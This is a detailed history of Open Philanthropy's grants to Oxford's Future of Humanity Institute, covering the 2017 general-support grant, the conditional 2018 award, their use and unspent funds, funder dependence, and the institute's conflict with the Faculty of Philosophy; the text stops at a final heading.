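# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 to 2018

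## The funder, the institute and the 2017 grant of £1.6 million

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that researches where donations might do the most good and advises donors on where to give. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of £1.6 million to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. FHI studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An award of up to £13.4 million followed in July 2018.

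The funder grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. The partners named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it began to operate independently in 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The organisation usually recommends grants to a donor, most often Good Ventures, which pays them. An employee called the grant investigator examines a proposal and makes the case for it, and senior colleagues decide whether to recommend it. Good Ventures lists the 2017 grant among its own as *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher by training, was the investigator for both the 2017 grant and the 2018 award.

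The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. It was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and administration. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. From about 2010 it shifted its focus to global catastrophes and AI. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on how machines might surpass human intelligence and why people might then fail to control them.

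Between 2005 and 2016, the institute received 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. The Martin School, which the technology writer James Martin endowed to promote interdisciplinary research at Oxford, gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin paid £0.9 million for a joint study of systemic risk in insurance. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016, and a private donor supplemented the second Martin School grant with £225,000.

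Those sums total a little over £4 million in eleven years. They evidently leave out some research grants, because the three shares total 100% without two large awards made in 2015. The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in its first round of AI safety grants. So by 2017 FHI was no longer poor, but much of its income was tied to particular projects.

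### The budget and the case for reserves

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), the grant was £1,620,452, or $1,995,425 at the time of conversion. It was for general support, so FHI could use it as it saw fit. FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, which were savings it could spend on anything, and to use the remaining £620,000 or so to support new junior staff. Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of posts, the salaries or a deadline for spending the money.

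The £1 million would raise FHI's reserves from about £327,000 to about £1.327 million. FHI was then taking in and spending around £1 million a year, so if all other income had stopped, the old reserves would have lasted about four months and the new ones about sixteen. But FHI planned to hire, and if its costs rose to £1.3 million a year, the new reserves would last about twelve months.

The danger was more a gap between grants than a total loss of income. Most of FHI's funding came from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy called lumpy and hard to predict. A research council typically pays for one project over a fixed term. When the money ends, the people on that project still need salaries, whether or not the next application has succeeded. With £327,000 in hand, a director can promise very little across such a gap. Open Philanthropy gave two examples of what a larger reserve would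 allow. FHI could make a candidate a firm job offer, where before it might have had to make the offer conditional on a pending grant. It could also assure existing staff that their pay would continue if one grant ran out before another began. In both cases, FHI would benefit from the reserve even if it never drew on it.

Sandberg's history supports the argument from the institute's side. He writes that in the early years researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and to fit in with their academic surroundings. He also reproduces a comment from the discussion forum LessWrong in which a member of the institute blamed its scattered output on a lack of unrestricted funds, which forced it to pursue academic money. These accounts come from people who wanted more unrestricted money, so they are not neutral, but they describe a specific problem that a general-support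 grant directly addressed.

### The biosecurity grant of 2016

In September 2016 Open Philanthropy had recommended a smaller grant of £88,922 ($115,652) so that FHI could hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) is only a few lines long. The funder considered this grant part of the larger one, which it made later "for logistical reasons", and referred readers to the larger grant's write-up for the reasoning. The two grants totalled about £1.71 million.

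Millett joined FHI in August 2016, according to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, but Open Philanthropy did not publish its case for paying him until the following March. It briefly explained that it thought FHI had a key staffing need in biosecurity and that Millett would meet it.

### The case for the grant

Beckstead considered Bostrom a particularly original and insightful thinker on AI, global catastrophic risks and technology strategy. He regarded *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of the risks of advanced AI to date, and had the impression that it had made more people aware of those risks. He thought a key potential benefit of the grant was that it might boost Bostrom's output.

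The book is good evidence of Bostrom's ability, but weaker evidence of what another £1.6 million would buy, because he wrote it under much the same shortage of money that the grant was supposed to relieve. He began it in 2009 as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk, and finished it while the Martin School, Amlin and a few private donors were funding FHI.

Beckstead described the other researchers in more general terms. He found them impressively broad, philosophically sophisticated, and close in their values to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy shared that outlook and listed the growth of the effective altruism community among its reasons for interest in the grant. General support lets the recipient choose its projects, so a funder has good reason to care about the recipient's values. A sceptic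 might still discount this part of the case, since it amounts to a funder approving of people who think as it does.

FHI also worked with Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, on technical problems of AI safety. Open Philanthropy valued this collaboration because it considered DeepMind one of the leading organisations in AI development, where research might reach the people who built the systems. By then the collaboration had produced at least one joint paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), co-written by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The paper deals with how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption.

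The remaining two arguments concerned the field more than the institute. Open Philanthropy called FHI a "shovel-ready" opportunity, a term for building projects that can start as soon as they are funded. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make AI risk a major priority that year and place a larger bet on it than on its other focus areas. Open Philanthropy was in a hurry and needed organisations that could absorb grants, and FHI already had a director, a staff and a reputation. But "shovel-ready" describes the grant only loosely, because more than 60% of the money was to go into savings.

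Open Philanthropy also knew of no other group with a comparable focus on strategic questions about AI and a comparable record of exploring them. These were, roughly, questions about how advanced AI might arrive and what people could do about it, rather than how to build a safe system. The claim is plausible for the time. As late as 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, almost all work on AI safety took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. The field had grown since, and Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which FHI's administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to found in 2012. But none of the newer centres had produced anything comparable to *Superintelligence*. This scarcity is a reason to support the field's main institution, but it doesn't show how much more that institution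 could usefully spend.

### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy published its doubts alongside its reasons for the grant, after FHI's staff had reviewed the text. It was unusually frank about those doubts for a funder that had just decided to support the organisation.

One doubt concerned supervision. In most sciences, a junior researcher works under a principal investigator, a senior researcher who helps to choose the problem, reads drafts and says when to drop a line of work. Open Philanthropy had the impression that FHI's junior researchers got little attention of this kind. It accepted that independence might have benefits, but thought that with more guidance they might choose better projects or carry them out more effectively. This doubt was more pressing than the funder acknowledged, because about £620,000 of the grant was for additional junior staff and the published plan did not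 provide for a senior researcher to guide them.

Open Philanthropy worried more about the institute's dependence on Bostrom, who seemed to be responsible for a substantial fraction of its most important work. Other funders already paid for his research, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, so new money could not buy much more of his time or give more people the benefit of his ability. The impact of extra funding might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that results would grow much more slowly than the budget. If, for example, Bostrom produced half of everything valuable at FHI and his output stayed fixed, doubling the rest of the institute would raise the total by only half, and by less if the new researchers were weaker or had less supervision. Open Philanthropy added that Bostrom had deliberately chosen to divide his attention this way, and that the choice was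 not necessarily unreasonable.

Beckstead hoped that the grant would increase Bostrom's output, yet Open Philanthropy also wrote that Bostrom's work already had funding. More money could still help, because a director with sixteen months of reserves may spend fewer weeks on grant applications and may drop projects that exist only to satisfy a research council. But Open Philanthropy described no such mechanism, so it did not explain how the grant would produce the most important benefit it hoped for.

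Open Philanthropy's third doubt was that FHI had relatively limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy. FHI had done some policy work. Bostrom had spoken at the United Nations in October 2015. In February 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, had held a workshop on existential risk for twenty academics and policymakers from five countries, and in January 2017 it published a report on diplomacy and existential risk. Beckstead had written a chapter with Toby Ord, another FHI researcher, for the British government's chief scientific adviser in 2014. These were occasional projects by people who mainly did other work, which is probably why the funder called FHI's experience limited. Open Philanthropy did not say how the grant would help, though some of the money later went towards FHI's Governance of AI Program.

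Finally, Open Philanthropy judged FHI's technical proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology to be somewhat limited. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, improves a program by training it on data. Researchers who write about a technology without knowing it well can miss important points, and specialists may then dismiss them even when they are right. This was the only concern for which the funder named a remedy, namely FHI's recent and forthcoming hires. Millett was to supply the expertise in biosecurity, and some other recent recruits, whom Open Philanthropy did not identify, had backgrounds in machine learning.

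The hiring plan therefore answered one of the four doubts. Nothing in the published case addressed the thin supervision or the reliance on one man, and the plan might have made both worse. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it rated FHI among the most impressive organisations with a strong focus on effective altruism, and it seems to have accepted that the weaknesses came with the strengths.

### Questions for follow-up

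The write-up ended with six questions that Open Philanthropy meant to come back to:

- What new staff had FHI hired, and what had they produced?
- What was the most important research to come from FHI's staff?
- Had the additional reserves been useful, and if so, how?
- How were the collaborations with industrial AI laboratories going?
- Had FHI succeeded in applying for other grants?
- What had Millett produced during his time at FHI?

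The questions are sensible but loose. Open Philanthropy set no date for answering them and did not say what answers would count as disappointing. It also did not ask directly about supervision or policy experience. The question about what the new staff had produced is relevant to the dependence on Bostrom, however, because good work from recent recruits would suggest that more funding could produce results without him.

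Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the answers. Sixteen months later it announced an award of up to about eight times as much. In *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, it wrote only that its earlier support had helped to fund part of the Governance of AI Program. When it recommended funding for doctoral posts at FHI in 2020, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups. That suggests its opinion of the institute was stable, but it is not evidence of what the 2017 money had achieved.

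A general change of practice probably explains some of the silence. Until September 2016 Open Philanthropy usually published an in-depth account of each grant. *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that it continued to do so for some grants after that, but no longer by default. Open Philanthropy gave the growing burden of sharing information as one reason, and thought it could get similar benefits from explaining its thinking in general. The long write-up of March 2017 was therefore more than the new policy required. The staff may well have put all six questions to FHI in private before they recommended the much larger award, but outside readers cannot compare the hopes of 2017 with the funder's own view of the results.

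### Beckstead's earlier post at FHI

Beckstead had worked at the institute he was assessing. In *About Me*, he writes that he was a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as an early employee. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the fellowship from June 2013 to November 2014, which puts his departure a little over two years before the grant. During the fellowship he was lead author of a policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. His co-authors included Bostrom, the institute's director, whose originality came first in Beckstead's case for the grant.

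Nick Beckstead's fellowship at FHI was public. The Centre for Effective Altruism's undated biography, *Nick Beckstead*, mentions both the fellowship and his job at Open Philanthropy. It also lists him as a board member of the centre, which partnered with FHI in the Global Priorities Project. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy disclosed the fellowship in its 2017 write-up. The version now online does not mention it, but Open Philanthropy may have deleted a disclosure that was originally there. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that public write-ups used to include such disclosures, but that in August 2017, five months after the FHI write-up appeared, the organisation generally stopped publishing them and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

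The internal rule is stricter and requires investigators to disclose potentially relevant relationships to the grant's approvers, who consider these before deciding. Open Philanthropy has since described a fuller procedure, in which its lawyers list each investigator's material conflicts and set a remedy. The remedy can be disclosure to the other approvers, a second assessment by an independent reviewer, or recusal. Open Philanthropy has not said which steps, if any, it took over FHI in 2017.

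Open Philanthropy defends the general practice of making grants to people its investigators know. It argues that investigators with deep experience of a field will sometimes know the applicants, and that ruling out every such grant would mean missing some of its best opportunities. That was a fair description of AI risk in 2017, when very few people knew the subject. In a talk that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey described himself as the Open Philanthropy program officer in charge of the area. He had also been a research fellow at FHI, and in September 2014 had posted an appeal on LessWrong for donations to it. Open Philanthropy named only Beckstead as investigator of the grant, and there is no record of what part Dewey played, if any. Familiarity with FHI may also have sharpened the criticism, since a former research fellow would know at first hand how much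 guidance junior researchers got. But it also meant a lack of distance, and the public case for the grant rested heavily on Beckstead's personal assessment of people he had worked with.

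## The 2018 award of up to £13.4 million: terms, purposes and published reasons

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the July 2018 support was a series of awards over three years totaling up to £13,428,434. The donors committed about £6 million at the start. FHI would receive the rest only as it succeeded in hiring.

These terms were tighter than those of the 2017 grant, which FHI could use as it saw fit and planned mostly to save. Spread evenly over three years, the full award came to almost £4.5 million a year, compared with the roughly £1 million a year FHI was spending in early 2017. FHI would have had to grow several times over to use it all, which is probably why Open Philanthropy held back more than half until it saw who joined.

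The condition protected the donors from paying for empty posts. It also helped FHI somewhat, because FHI could advertise a job knowing it would probably receive the money if it found a suitable candidate. But Open Philanthropy did not publish what counted as successful hiring, how many people it expected FHI to hire, or who would judge whether a hire qualified. FHI also could not hire as it liked, because the Faculty of Philosophy controlled its appointments.

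### Reconciling the published figures

The Oxford Martin School announced the award on 10 October 2018 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), which gives a slightly lower maximum of £13.3 million. The Good Ventures website has an older copy of Open Philanthropy's text with a third set of figures.

| Publisher | Date of figures | Ceiling | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
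| Oxford Martin School | October 2018 | £13.3 million | £6 million |
| Good Ventures | September 2019 | £13,328,434 | $12,066,810 |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | £13,428,434 | $12,250,810 |

The figures differ because Open Philanthropy revised them in November 2018, June and September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021. The Good Ventures copy includes revisions only up to September 2019, so the ceiling rose by exactly £100,000 in one or both of the last two revisions. Open Philanthropy did not explain the increase. Oxford's figure of £13.3 million is the earlier ceiling, rounded.

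The initial £6 million was worth about $8 million at the mid-2018 exchange rate. By September 2019 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.07 million, roughly half as much again. Over the next sixteen months it added only $184,000, and most of that may be the extra £100,000, then worth about $135,000. Very little of the conditional money can therefore have become available to FHI after September 2019.

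Open Philanthropy also recommended two separate grants, totalling £1,298,023, for FHI to hire future members of its Research Scholars Programme, which offered two-year posts to early-career researchers. A committee set the size of those grants, and they did not count towards the 2018 award's £13.4 million ceiling.

Open Philanthropy committed about 69% of the final ceiling, at mid-2018 exchange rates. The share depends on the exchange rate because Open Philanthropy published the ceiling in pounds and the commitments in dollars. A pound was worth about $1.33 in mid-2018, which makes the ceiling about $17.8 million. Open Philanthropy used almost exactly that rate when it converted a separate gift to Oxford, for research on the politics of AI, from £323,646 to $429,770.

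The true share may be slightly higher, because Open Philanthropy appears to have converted each instalment at the exchange rate on the day, and the pound was sometimes weaker. The two grants for the Research Scholars Programme imply a rate of about $1.22 to the pound. If Open Philanthropy converted the first £6 million at $1.33 and everything after it at $1.22, its commitments came to about £9.5 million, or 71% of the ceiling. On either assumption, about £4 million remained uncommitted in January 2021. FHI also left part of the committed money unspent.

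### What the money was for

The award was to support work on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and on macrostrategy, FHI's term for research on how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. Open Philanthropy listed the largest parts as an education and training programme under FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, and recruiting and retaining staff in biosecurity and in the institute's Governance of AI Program (GovAI).

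The Oxford Martin School added that Cotton-Barratt's programme was the Research Scholars Programme and that the award would cover its costs until 2021. It also said that FHI scholarships would fully fund the studies of up to eight graduate students. The work on AI would include technical safety research, on how to build systems that behave as intended, and governance research, on how institutions should manage the technology.

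Neither Open Philanthropy nor Oxford published a breakdown by purpose, so their accounts don't show how much was for GovAI or biosecurity, or whether macrostrategy got more than a small remainder. Counting the entire award as spending on AI safety therefore gives too high a total. Open Philanthropy filed the award under global catastrophic risks in general, although it had filed the 2017 grant under AI.

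The award's purposes correspond to some of the doubts that Open Philanthropy had published in 2017. The largest parts of the award were for work by people other than Bostrom, and the new programme for junior researchers had a named leader. Open Philanthropy may have intended these as remedies, but it did not present them that way.

### Was it a record?

Oxford called the donation the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. It did not name the previous record, so it is unclear whether the £6 million promised at the outset would have set the record on its own.

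The award was also Open Philanthropy's largest to FHI. The commitments of $12.25 million were about six times the 2017 grant. The next largest in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the institute is $3,121,861 for the Research Scholars Programme in 2021.

Open Philanthropy had already recommended a grant larger than FHI's 2018 award. In March 2017, the same month as its £1.6 million for FHI, it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. FHI's maximum award in 2018 was about 60% of the OpenAI grant.

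FHI's award was smaller than a five-year grant made the same year to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described that grant as the year's largest in the field. He listed highlights from six programmes and did not mention FHI.

### The published reasons

In the Oxford announcement, Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the donation "a nice apple specifically for the foal". Beckstead, speaking for Open Philanthropy in the same announcement, said that FHI had made major contributions to the study of risks from advanced AI and other issues affecting humanity's long-term future. He hoped the money would expand this work and give talented new people a way into the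 field.

Beckstead's two sentences are the closest thing to a published case for the award. Open Philanthropy's write-up is six sentences long and covers the sums, the purposes and the earlier grants. Unlike the 2017 write-up, it contains no reservations or questions for follow-up, although the award was several times larger. Readers could not learn whether Open Philanthropy still held its earlier doubts, how it had set the ceiling, or what results would persuade it to renew its support.

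The brevity was consistent with Open Philanthropy's policy since September 2016. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the case for a grant had become harder to make to outsiders because much of it relied on long conversations with experts. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that gave only a broad outline of the case for working on AI risk. He also found that useful criticism came mostly from people who knew the subject and seldom from the general public. He added that in contentious areas, including AI risk, publishing more could lead to misunderstanding or help opponents.

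Karnofsky also explained that program officers had once produced a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff prepared the public version. The write-up of the FHI award carries a note that Beckstead reviewed it but did not write it. A longer internal case for the grant very likely exists, so the six public sentences are poor evidence of how carefully Open Philanthropy examined the proposal.

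Still, the policy did not require such a short account. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would focus its detailed write-ups on grants that best represented its thinking or would interest readers. It wrote at length about the OpenAI grant largely because that grant was large and unusually structured. The FHI award was also large for the field, and its structure was unusual enough to need five revisions. Open Philanthropy has given two general reasons for saying little about a grant, which are to save staff time and to respect a recipient's discomfort with what Open Philanthropy would want to publish. It has not said whether either applied to FHI.

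The 2018 write-up contains no pros and cons, so when Open Philanthropy later referred to the pros and cons in its past write-ups on FHI, it must have meant mainly the March 2017 write-up. That remained the only full public assessment of FHI by its biggest funder, even after the institute had changed considerably.

### Dependence on a single funder

The award made FHI much more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The sums committed under it came to roughly £3 million a year for three years. If FHI's other income had stayed near £1 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about three-quarters of the total.

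In its account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI, which had other large donors, but less comfortable with its share at other, unnamed recipients working on AI risk. Sixteen months later it offered FHI more than four times the institute's annual budget for each of three years.

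*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, is the best-known criticism of this pattern. They argued that research on existential risk relied on an unrepresentative set of values, including the belief that humanity's potential lies in a vast, technologically advanced future. They also wrote that billionaires and millionaires disproportionately funded the field and often held advisory positions in it, and that it was risky to give so small a minority privileged influence over decisions that affect everyone.

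Their examples included FHI, which they said had received money from Elon Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. That figure matches the grants of 2016, 2017 and 2018, which total $14.4 million, but seems to omit the later grants for research scholars and doctoral students, which bring the total to $20 million. *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, also gives a total of over $20 million by July 2022. It lists only one other funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with nearly $250,000, but leaves out FHI's academic grants.

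Campos and Schiff described the same concentration across the field in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They found that Open Philanthropy quickly became the main grantmaker for work on extreme risks from AI, with $330 million in grants by 2023. They credited it with sustaining FHI, among others, and thought that funding on this scale had let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. A funder can shape a field without instructing researchers, by choosing which posts to pay for. The 2018 award did this openly by favouring training, biosecurity and AI governance.

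Cremer made a more serious allegation in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post published alongside the paper. She wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Some had told her and Kemp privately that people who criticised leading figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought it was harmful either way. She called for more diverse sources of money, less reliance on technology billionaires and more transparent funding decisions.

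Several grantmakers replied in the comments. One, almost certainly Beckstead since others in the discussion called him Nick, wrote that such criticism would not count against its authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned that funders would be upset had not spoken for Open Philanthropy, and that discouraging this sort of work could do substantial harm. A sceptical commenter asked what the attempts to prevent publication had involved and whether the threat to funding was real.

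Cremer gave no example of Open Philanthropy punishing a critic, and the assurances have some value because the grantmakers gave them in public. But even a researcher at FHI who trusted them completely would have had few other sources of funding if Open Philanthropy had lost interest in the subject.

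## How the Future of Humanity Institute used the money, and what stayed unspent

FHI expanded quickly on Open Philanthropy's money. According to Sandberg, it reached around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, and hosted a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visiting academics. By October 2019 its offices were so full that people put desks wherever they could find space. Researchers could now set up their own groups within the institute and run them with wide autonomy.

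It is hard to tell which grant paid for which work, because FHI does not appear to have published accounts for either the 2017 grant or the 2018 award, and its researchers also had money from the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute. The 2018 award probably helped fund work on the purposes it named, but often the only evidence is the work's date. The evidence is strongest for the work of Piers Millett and the research scholars, whose posts Open Philanthropy set out to fund.

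### The Research Scholars Programme

Sandberg writes that FHI's job advertisements attracted great interest, but that applicants often seemed too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The Research Scholars Programme was meant to remedy this by giving promising young researchers two years at the institute. Nine of about 150 applicants started in the first intake, in October 2018, and ten of about 250 joined in the second. FHI planned to take eight in the third.

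These figures come from Rose Hadshar (2020), the programme's project manager, who discussed the programme on the EA Forum that August. She recalled that just under half of the successful applicants were entirely unknown to the selection committee before they applied. The programme therefore recruited from outside the institute's circle, although one scholar wrote that its "extremely consequentialist flavour" took some getting used to.

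Hadshar also published comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars, which are the closest thing to a public review of the programme. Many valued the freedom and the company. Several found the lack of structure hard, and one advised newcomers to expect "little guidance or structure". Another, trained in mathematics, said they had to choose between methods from any discipline without the experience to tell whether a paper was good or progress was too slow. A third wanted more senior people who could give guidance in a particular subject.

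These complaints closely resemble Open Philanthropy's 2017 doubt about the supervision of junior researchers. FHI had tried to provide more support through six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews, an advisory board and, by default, something like a supervisor for each project, but some scholars still wanted more. Hadshar, who published the comments while inviting applications for the third intake, warned that they were probably not representative.

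Ten scholars left in autumn 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of the eight who agreed to make them public. Most of the eight stayed in research close to FHI's interests, at least at first. Three stayed to work at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk as an AI safety researcher and Max Daniel as project manager for the scholars. Ashwin Acharya joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to run a new research institute. The other two went on to further degrees.

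The programme also produced some publications. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, worked with two research scholars on a test of whether AI systems give truthful answers, and that major developers still use it. Daniel, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg wrote a 2020 paper on defences against human extinction. Work by scholars can be most plausibly attributed to the 2018 award.

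### Doctoral scholarships

The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* opened FHI's scholarships to doctoral students starting in 2019–2020. Students would get funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. The university invited candidates from fields including computer science, economics, international relations and philosophy.

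Sandberg reports that students came from nearly every academic division of the university and studied subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. He does not give the number of scholarships awarded, so it is unclear whether FHI filled all eight planned places.

### Biosecurity before and during the pandemic

Before the pandemic, Millett and his colleagues on the biosecurity team worked mainly on the misuse of biotechnology. In 2019 Gregory Lewis, Millett and three colleagues published a paper on information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. A 2020 paper led by Lewis examined the benefits of being able to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Also in 2020, Nelson and Sandberg modelled which kinds of people would pose the greatest risk as biotechnology improved.

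The team noticed the coronavirus outbreak early in 2020 and advised colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting project, which gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments and, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. A study in *Science* by Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well government measures had worked against the virus. In 2021 Lewis and David Manheim compiled a record of incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity had exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Millett, Lewis and Nelson also helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks.

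This is a substantial amount of work for a small team, and it at least partly answers the funder's 2017 question about what Millett had produced. Lewis and Nelson worked in an area the 2018 award was meant to support, but Sandberg does not say who paid their salaries or funded the pandemic studies.

### Technical AI safety and macrostrategy

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI might take the form of many specialised services, with little need for a single system that pursues its own goals. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues discussed how to develop and govern AI systems that do not lie. In macrostrategy, Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that there may be a level of technology at which a civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it achieves the right kind of global coordination. Toby Ord's book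 *The Precipice* (2020) introduced existential risk to a wide readership.

These are among FHI's best-known works, but they are weak evidence of what the extra money bought, because Bostrom, Ord and Drexler had all been at the institute for years before 2017. The grants may have given them more security and better colleagues, but they might well have written much the same things without either.

### Why the award stalled

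Sandberg writes that "a large part" of the 2018 award remained unspent. He blames this on the Faculty's limited administrative capacity to hire and on the hiring freezes it later imposed.

Before FHI could use the conditional money, it had to find a candidate, the Faculty had to make the appointment, and Open Philanthropy had to release the funds. If the Faculty could process only a few appointments a year, a larger award would not lead to more, and the money for the unfilled posts would stay with the donors.

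The award's priorities made this harder, because many of the best candidates in biosecurity and AI governance would not have been philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from outside philosophy, and that the rules also excluded candidates without conventional academic backgrounds.

FHI also had to hire constantly to stay the same size. It gave people contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to about 30% of them. If all 40 staff had been on these contracts, about 16 contracts would have ended each year and FHI would have needed about 11 replacements. Without hiring, it would have shrunk by roughly half in two years.

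The freeze began in 2020. Sandberg and FHI's closing statement say the Faculty imposed it and that it covered fundraising as well as hiring. Ough writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze in late 2020 and that it was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. He reports that by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

The freeze cannot explain the whole delay, because Open Philanthropy had almost stopped committing new money under the award after September 2019, about a year before the freeze. The Faculty's limited capacity is a plausible cause, and the pandemic may have slowed recruitment from the spring of 2020. FHI had also run out of office space by then.

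Neither FHI nor Open Philanthropy has published the unspent sum or explained what became of it. About £4 million of the ceiling was still uncommitted in January 2021, and that alone might be the "large part" Sandberg meant. If so, the money stayed with the donors, who could give it to someone else. Some of the committed money probably went unspent too, because people were leaving and FHI could seldom replace them. It is unclear whether Oxford returned, kept or repurposed any such money.

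### The dispute with the Faculty

FHI's staff thought the bureaucracy was absurd. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit wanted to extend FHI's pandemic forecasts to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic funding. Ough writes that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

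Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and other restrictions were designed to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement, saying that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's important contribution to its field.

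The Faculty's case is therefore known mostly from people on FHI's side. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff annoyed administrators by travelling without risk assessments and using Gmail instead of the university's email system. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that during his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Global Priorities Institute, a younger centre with related interests and a more conventional academic style, was part of the same Faculty and outlasted FHI, so such a centre could evidently operate under the Faculty's rules.

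Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it made serious missteps because it misjudged how others in the university would receive its messages. He also thinks it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew. In a letter written when he resigned in August 2021, which he later showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

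These admissions are credible because they come from people who admired FHI and had reason to defend it. The claim that the Faculty wanted to hold the institute back has less support, since it rests on the impressions of people who were frustrated with the Faculty. A lack of operational capacity is a simpler explanation that fits both accounts. Bostrom says the university told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and Sandberg explains the unspent money in a similar way. An award designed to make FHI several times larger would have strained that capacity further.

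At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy argued to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds.

### New grants while old money lay unspent

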